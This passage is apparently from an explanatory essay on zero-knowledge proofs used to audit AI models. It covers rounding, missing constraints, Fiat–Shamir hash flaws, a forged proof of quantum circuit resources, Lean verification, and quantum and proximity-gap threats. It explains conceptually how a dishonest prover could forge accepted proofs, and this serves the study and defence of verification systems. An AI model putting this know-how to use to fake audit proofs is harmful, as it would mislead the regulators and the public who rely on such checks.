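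Cautious rounding also rejects some true claims. If each product were 0.164, the highest score would be 0.492, but rounding up would still give 0.51. A finer scale reduces this problem, but the proof usually takes more computation. Even so, Baluta and colleagues report proofs of individual fairness up to two orders of magnitude faster than the best earlier protocol.

A sound certificate for an integer model is little evidence about a copy that is rounded differently. Tech Policy Press' *the model you audit is not the model you ship* argues that developers should retest quantised models for bias in long, open-ended answers, even if the models already pass short tests. *Zero-Knowledge AI Inference with High Precision* (Riasi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this gap with proofs of inference for standard floating-point numbers.

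### Missing equations

If the programmer forgets one of the constraints that a proof has to satisfy, a dishonest prover may find numbers that satisfy all the others but don't come from the model.

Rounding shows how easily this can happen. To cut 124,500 back by a factor of 1,000, the prover supplies a quotient q and a remainder r such that

124,500 = 1,000q + r, with 0 ≤ r < 1,000.

The only solution is q = 124 and r = 500. Without the limits on r, q = 900 and r = −775,500 would also work, so a dishonest prover could replace 0.124 with 0.9 during the computation. The verifier sees only the proof and could not detect the change.

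Programmers are nevertheless tempted to remove checks, because every constraint adds proving time. In *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits*, Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied two frameworks that translate models into constraints. These frameworks give each operation all the checks it would need on its own, so neighbouring operations often check the same number twice. If one check limits a number to between 0 and 1,000 and another limits it to between 0 and 500, the first is unnecessary.

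Even if each check is redundant given the others, removing several can let invalid values pass. Suppose x + y = 10, and separate checks require x and y to lie between 0 and 10. Given the sum, each check implies the other, so a programmer can safely remove one. If the programmer removes both, x = 50 and y = −40 will pass.

The tool that Xue and colleagues built records which constraints each bound follows from, and it deletes a check only if the remaining constraints still imply it without circular reasoning. It removed 25.5% of constraints on average and up to 48.7%, which cut proving time by 33.4% on average. Existing optimisers removed at most 0.4%. The tool guarantees only that the smaller circuit is as sound as the original, so if the framework left out a check, the smaller circuit will lack it too.

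### A hash in place of the verifier

The Fiat–Shamir transform replaces the verifier's random challenge with a hash. The hash has to cover everything the prover should have fixed before seeing the challenge. If a programmer leaves a message out of the hash, a dishonest prover can learn the challenge first and then choose that message to fit. Auditors have found such mistakes in real verifiers, and programmers can fix them once they know about them.

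A harder problem is that the usual security proofs treat the hash as a perfectly random function, while a real hash function is a short public program. Cryptographers had long known of artificial protocols that are secure with a perfectly random function but insecure with any real hash. *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) showed the same failure in a standard protocol of a type used in practice. Roughly, the attack uses a specially written program that computes the hash function itself, so the challenge depends on the computation it is supposed to test. *How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) extended the result to R1CS, a common constraint format.

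In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* (2025), Schneier called the affected cases still highly contrived but said the result rules out a general proof that Fiat–Shamir is secure. An ordinary neural network doesn't need to compute a hash function, but recursive proofs do because they check other proofs. Cryptography Engineering's *How to prove false statements? (Part 3)* lists recursion as part of the background for understanding the new attack.

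The developer should therefore not write the program that a proof of training covers. A regulator can publish the program in advance, or at least inspect it. The regulator can also send random challenges itself, as in *ZKBoost*, which removes the need for the hash, but the proof will then convince only the regulator.

### The forged quantum record

In spring 2026, Google's quantum researchers found a more efficient way for future quantum computers to break elliptic curve cryptography, which protects cryptocurrencies and much else. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* explains that they kept the method secret to avoid helping attackers and published a zero-knowledge proof instead. A simulator running inside SP1, a zero-knowledge virtual machine, tested their secret quantum circuit on 9,024 random inputs and counted the resources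 the circuit needed.

Two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits published a proof with better figures that passed the same check (*We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, 2026).

| Resource | Google's circuit with fewer gates | Google's circuit with fewer qubits | Trail of Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total operations | 17 million | 17 million | 8.3 million |
| Qubits | 1,425 | 1,175 | 1,164 |
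| Toffoli gates, an expensive type of operation | 2.1 million | 2.7 million | 0 |

The circuit behind the forged proof could not run on a quantum computer, and it actually used almost 6 million Toffoli gates. Those gates went uncounted because the simulator did not check that the secret input was well formed. The simulator also allowed irreversible operations, which the rules for such circuits forbid. Trail of Bits thinks the programmers turned off some memory-safety checks to reduce proving time.

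SP1 and its cryptography worked as intended. The proof correctly showed that the simulator had run and reported those numbers, but the numbers were wrong. Google fixed the simulator, and its scientific claims were unaffected. According to PostQuantum, another researcher, Schrottenloher, later reconstructed Google's circuits, so other people now have evidence that doesn't depend on the proof. A hospital's records are supposed to stay secret permanently, so a faulty proof about them might never be corrected in this way.

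Like Google's proof, the plan by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues for checking large training runs uses a public program in a virtual machine to read a secret description, in this case of the model. Their program would have to reject every malformed description a dishonest developer could write. Publishing the program would help, since Trail of Bits found the mistakes only because Google had released its simulator and instructions.

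### Proofs about the software

Testing can miss mistakes like these, so some developers now write machine-checked proofs about their proof systems. Many use Lean, a language for mathematical proofs in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. Anthropic's team used Lean to prove that FlashProve's protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge.

FlashProve has two verifiers, one written in C++ for everyday use and a slower one written in Lean. According to Pogorelec, the Lean proofs establish that the slower verifier accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The two verifiers agreed on every test proof, but they could still disagree on an untested one. In an important dispute, a regulator could run the slower verifier as well.

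Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the protocol in Lean and the running code all match. Checking this means reading the Lean statements and comparing them by hand with the paper and the code, and the release includes an interactive tool to help. Nobody has formally verified the prover. A bug in it shouldn't make a sound verifier accept a false statement, but it could leak the weights, for example if the random numbers that hide them are predictable.

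A correct Lean proof is also of little use if it proves the wrong statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends several tests for AI-written Lean code before anyone relies on it, and notes that Lean itself has had a soundness bug. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that AI has made proofs so much easier to produce that the difficult part is now specifying what the software should do. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal describes using Claude to formalise the main theorems behind VEIL, a tool that adds zero-knowledge to hash-based proof systems. VEIL depends on thirty pages of new arguments, and Dalal doesn't consider the Lean check a substitute for peer review.

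The forged quantum record shows why it matters which statement is proved. The Ethereum Foundation describes a formal verification of SP1 that covers the soundness of certain processor instructions. Even if every instruction were correct, SP1 would still have run Google's faulty simulator and proved its output.

Researchers are starting to extend proofs from protocols to running code. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) translate production code into Lean and let AI systems search for the proofs. They have applied this method to parts of Plonky3, a toolkit for building proof systems. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) goes further, proving security properties of the unmodified machine code of the software library behind the Signal messaging protocol. The proofs take about 6.5 million lines of Lean. People still have to trust about 26,000 lines that describe the processor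 and the properties to be proved.

The method also works on software other than messaging apps. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. A similar proof for FlashProve's C++ verifier would remove one of the comparisons that people now have to make by hand.

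### What a quantum computer would break

A proof system is insecure if its mathematical assumptions fail, even if its software has no bugs. Many systems assume that nobody can recover a secret exponent from a public value. In the toy example modulo 23, that means working out 7 from 13. Real systems use points on elliptic curves instead of these small numbers, and no ordinary computer can recover the exponent in a reasonable time. A large quantum computer could do it with Shor's 1994 algorithm.

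KZG commitments, which many short proofs use, depend on this assumption. They fix a polynomial by its value at a secret point s, which the people who set up the system are supposed to destroy. If s = 4, the polynomials x + 1 and 2x − 3 have the same commitment, because both equal 5 when x = 4. A developer normally can't exploit this without knowing s, but a quantum computer could recover s from the public settings. The developer could then commit to one model and prove things about another.

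BLS signatures fail in a similar way. An attacker with a quantum computer could derive the hospital's secret key from its public key and sign invented patient records. Any scheme that relies on the source's signature, as *ZKPROV* does, would accept those records as genuine.

Google's new estimates make this a more pressing concern. According to Trail of Bits' summary of them, the first quantum computers able to run the attack could break an elliptic-curve key in as little as 9 minutes. Aaronson's *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* describes a Caltech result from the same week that reduces the overhead of quantum error correction. The proof that Google's secret circuit exists is also vulnerable to the attack, because it uses Groth16, a proof system based on elliptic curves.

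Hash-based proof systems don't rely on hidden exponents. Grover's algorithm, the best general quantum search method, would reduce the guesses needed to find a hash's input from 2²⁵⁶ to about 2¹²⁸, which is still far too many to try. FlashProve is hash-based, and according to Razzaq, Anthropic says it offers post-quantum security. But if the hospital signed the dataset with BLS, a hash-based proof of training would not stop someone with a powerful enough quantum computer from forging the signature.

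### A false conjecture about hash-based proofs

Hash-based systems have had a setback unrelated to quantum computers. The prover writes the secret data as a polynomial and commits to a table of its values. The table might have twice as many entries as needed to determine the polynomial. The verifier opens a few random entries to check that the table is close to a valid one.

To save work, the verifier usually checks a random mixture of many tables. This is safe only if a bad table makes almost every mixture bad. For tables twice the necessary length, cryptographers have proved this for up to about 29% wrong entries, and many conjectured that it held up to nearly 50%. The verifier has to open more entries if it relies on the lower limit. If each opened entry has a 50% chance of exposing a cheat, opening 100 entries reduces the chance of missing it to 2⁻¹⁰⁰. At 29%, the verifier needs about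 200 entries to achieve the same result.

Crites and Stewart (2025), in *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures*, disproved several versions of the proximity gaps conjecture, which many modern systems relied on for their security and efficiency. Krachun, Kazanin and Haböck (2026), in *Failure of proximity gaps close to capacity*, found a simple counterexample close to the theoretical limit. Fenzi and Sanso (2025) described attacks that affect settings used in practice.

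zkSecurity's *Proximity Gaps* notes that many commentators called these results a huge blow. The damage looks repairable, because designers can go back to the proven limit and have the verifier open about twice as many entries. That makes proofs larger, and anyone comparing the speed or size of two systems should check whether their security figures still depend on the conjecture.

The lattice results that Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 do not affect these systems, because none of them uses lattice cryptography. KZG and BLS use elliptic curves, and FlashProve uses hashes. The main paper gives a faster quantum attack on certain lattice problems. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group found that the attack doesn't break ML-DSA, a US standard for lattice-based signatures, but expects the attack to improve.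 That would matter to a hospital that replaced BLS with ML-DSA.

In December, The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) also reported unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use. US officials saw no immediate and widespread threat. Until someone publishes the details, outsiders can't tell whether the discoveries affect elliptic-curve proofs.

### Old proofs

Suppose a developer proves a training run with KZG commitments in 2026, and a publisher disputes the training data in 2040, after quantum computers have broken elliptic curves. The proof is still good evidence if a reliable log shows that it existed in 2026, before anyone could have forged it with a quantum computer. Without such a record, someone could have forged the proof shortly before the dispute.

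If the log's operator signed its roots with an elliptic-curve key, a forger could use a sufficiently powerful quantum computer to break the key and sign a false, backdated root. Independent copies of the roots would expose the forgery. The operator can also re-sign the old roots with a quantum-resistant method before elliptic-curve signatures can be forged.

Even if a proof is correctly dated, in 2040 the developer could open its old KZG commitment to a different dataset and prove that the publisher's books aren't in it. To prevent this, the developer would have to commit to the original data again with a hash-based method while elliptic curves are still secure, prove that both commitments are to the same data, and log that proof.

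A proof's secrecy may last longer than its soundness, because some proofs, like perfectly hiding commitments, hide the witness even from an attacker with unlimited computing power. Encrypted copies of the witness may be less safe. If the developer sends patient records to an outside proving company over a connection that uses elliptic-curve cryptography, an eavesdropper can store the traffic now and decrypt it once a large enough quantum computer exists.
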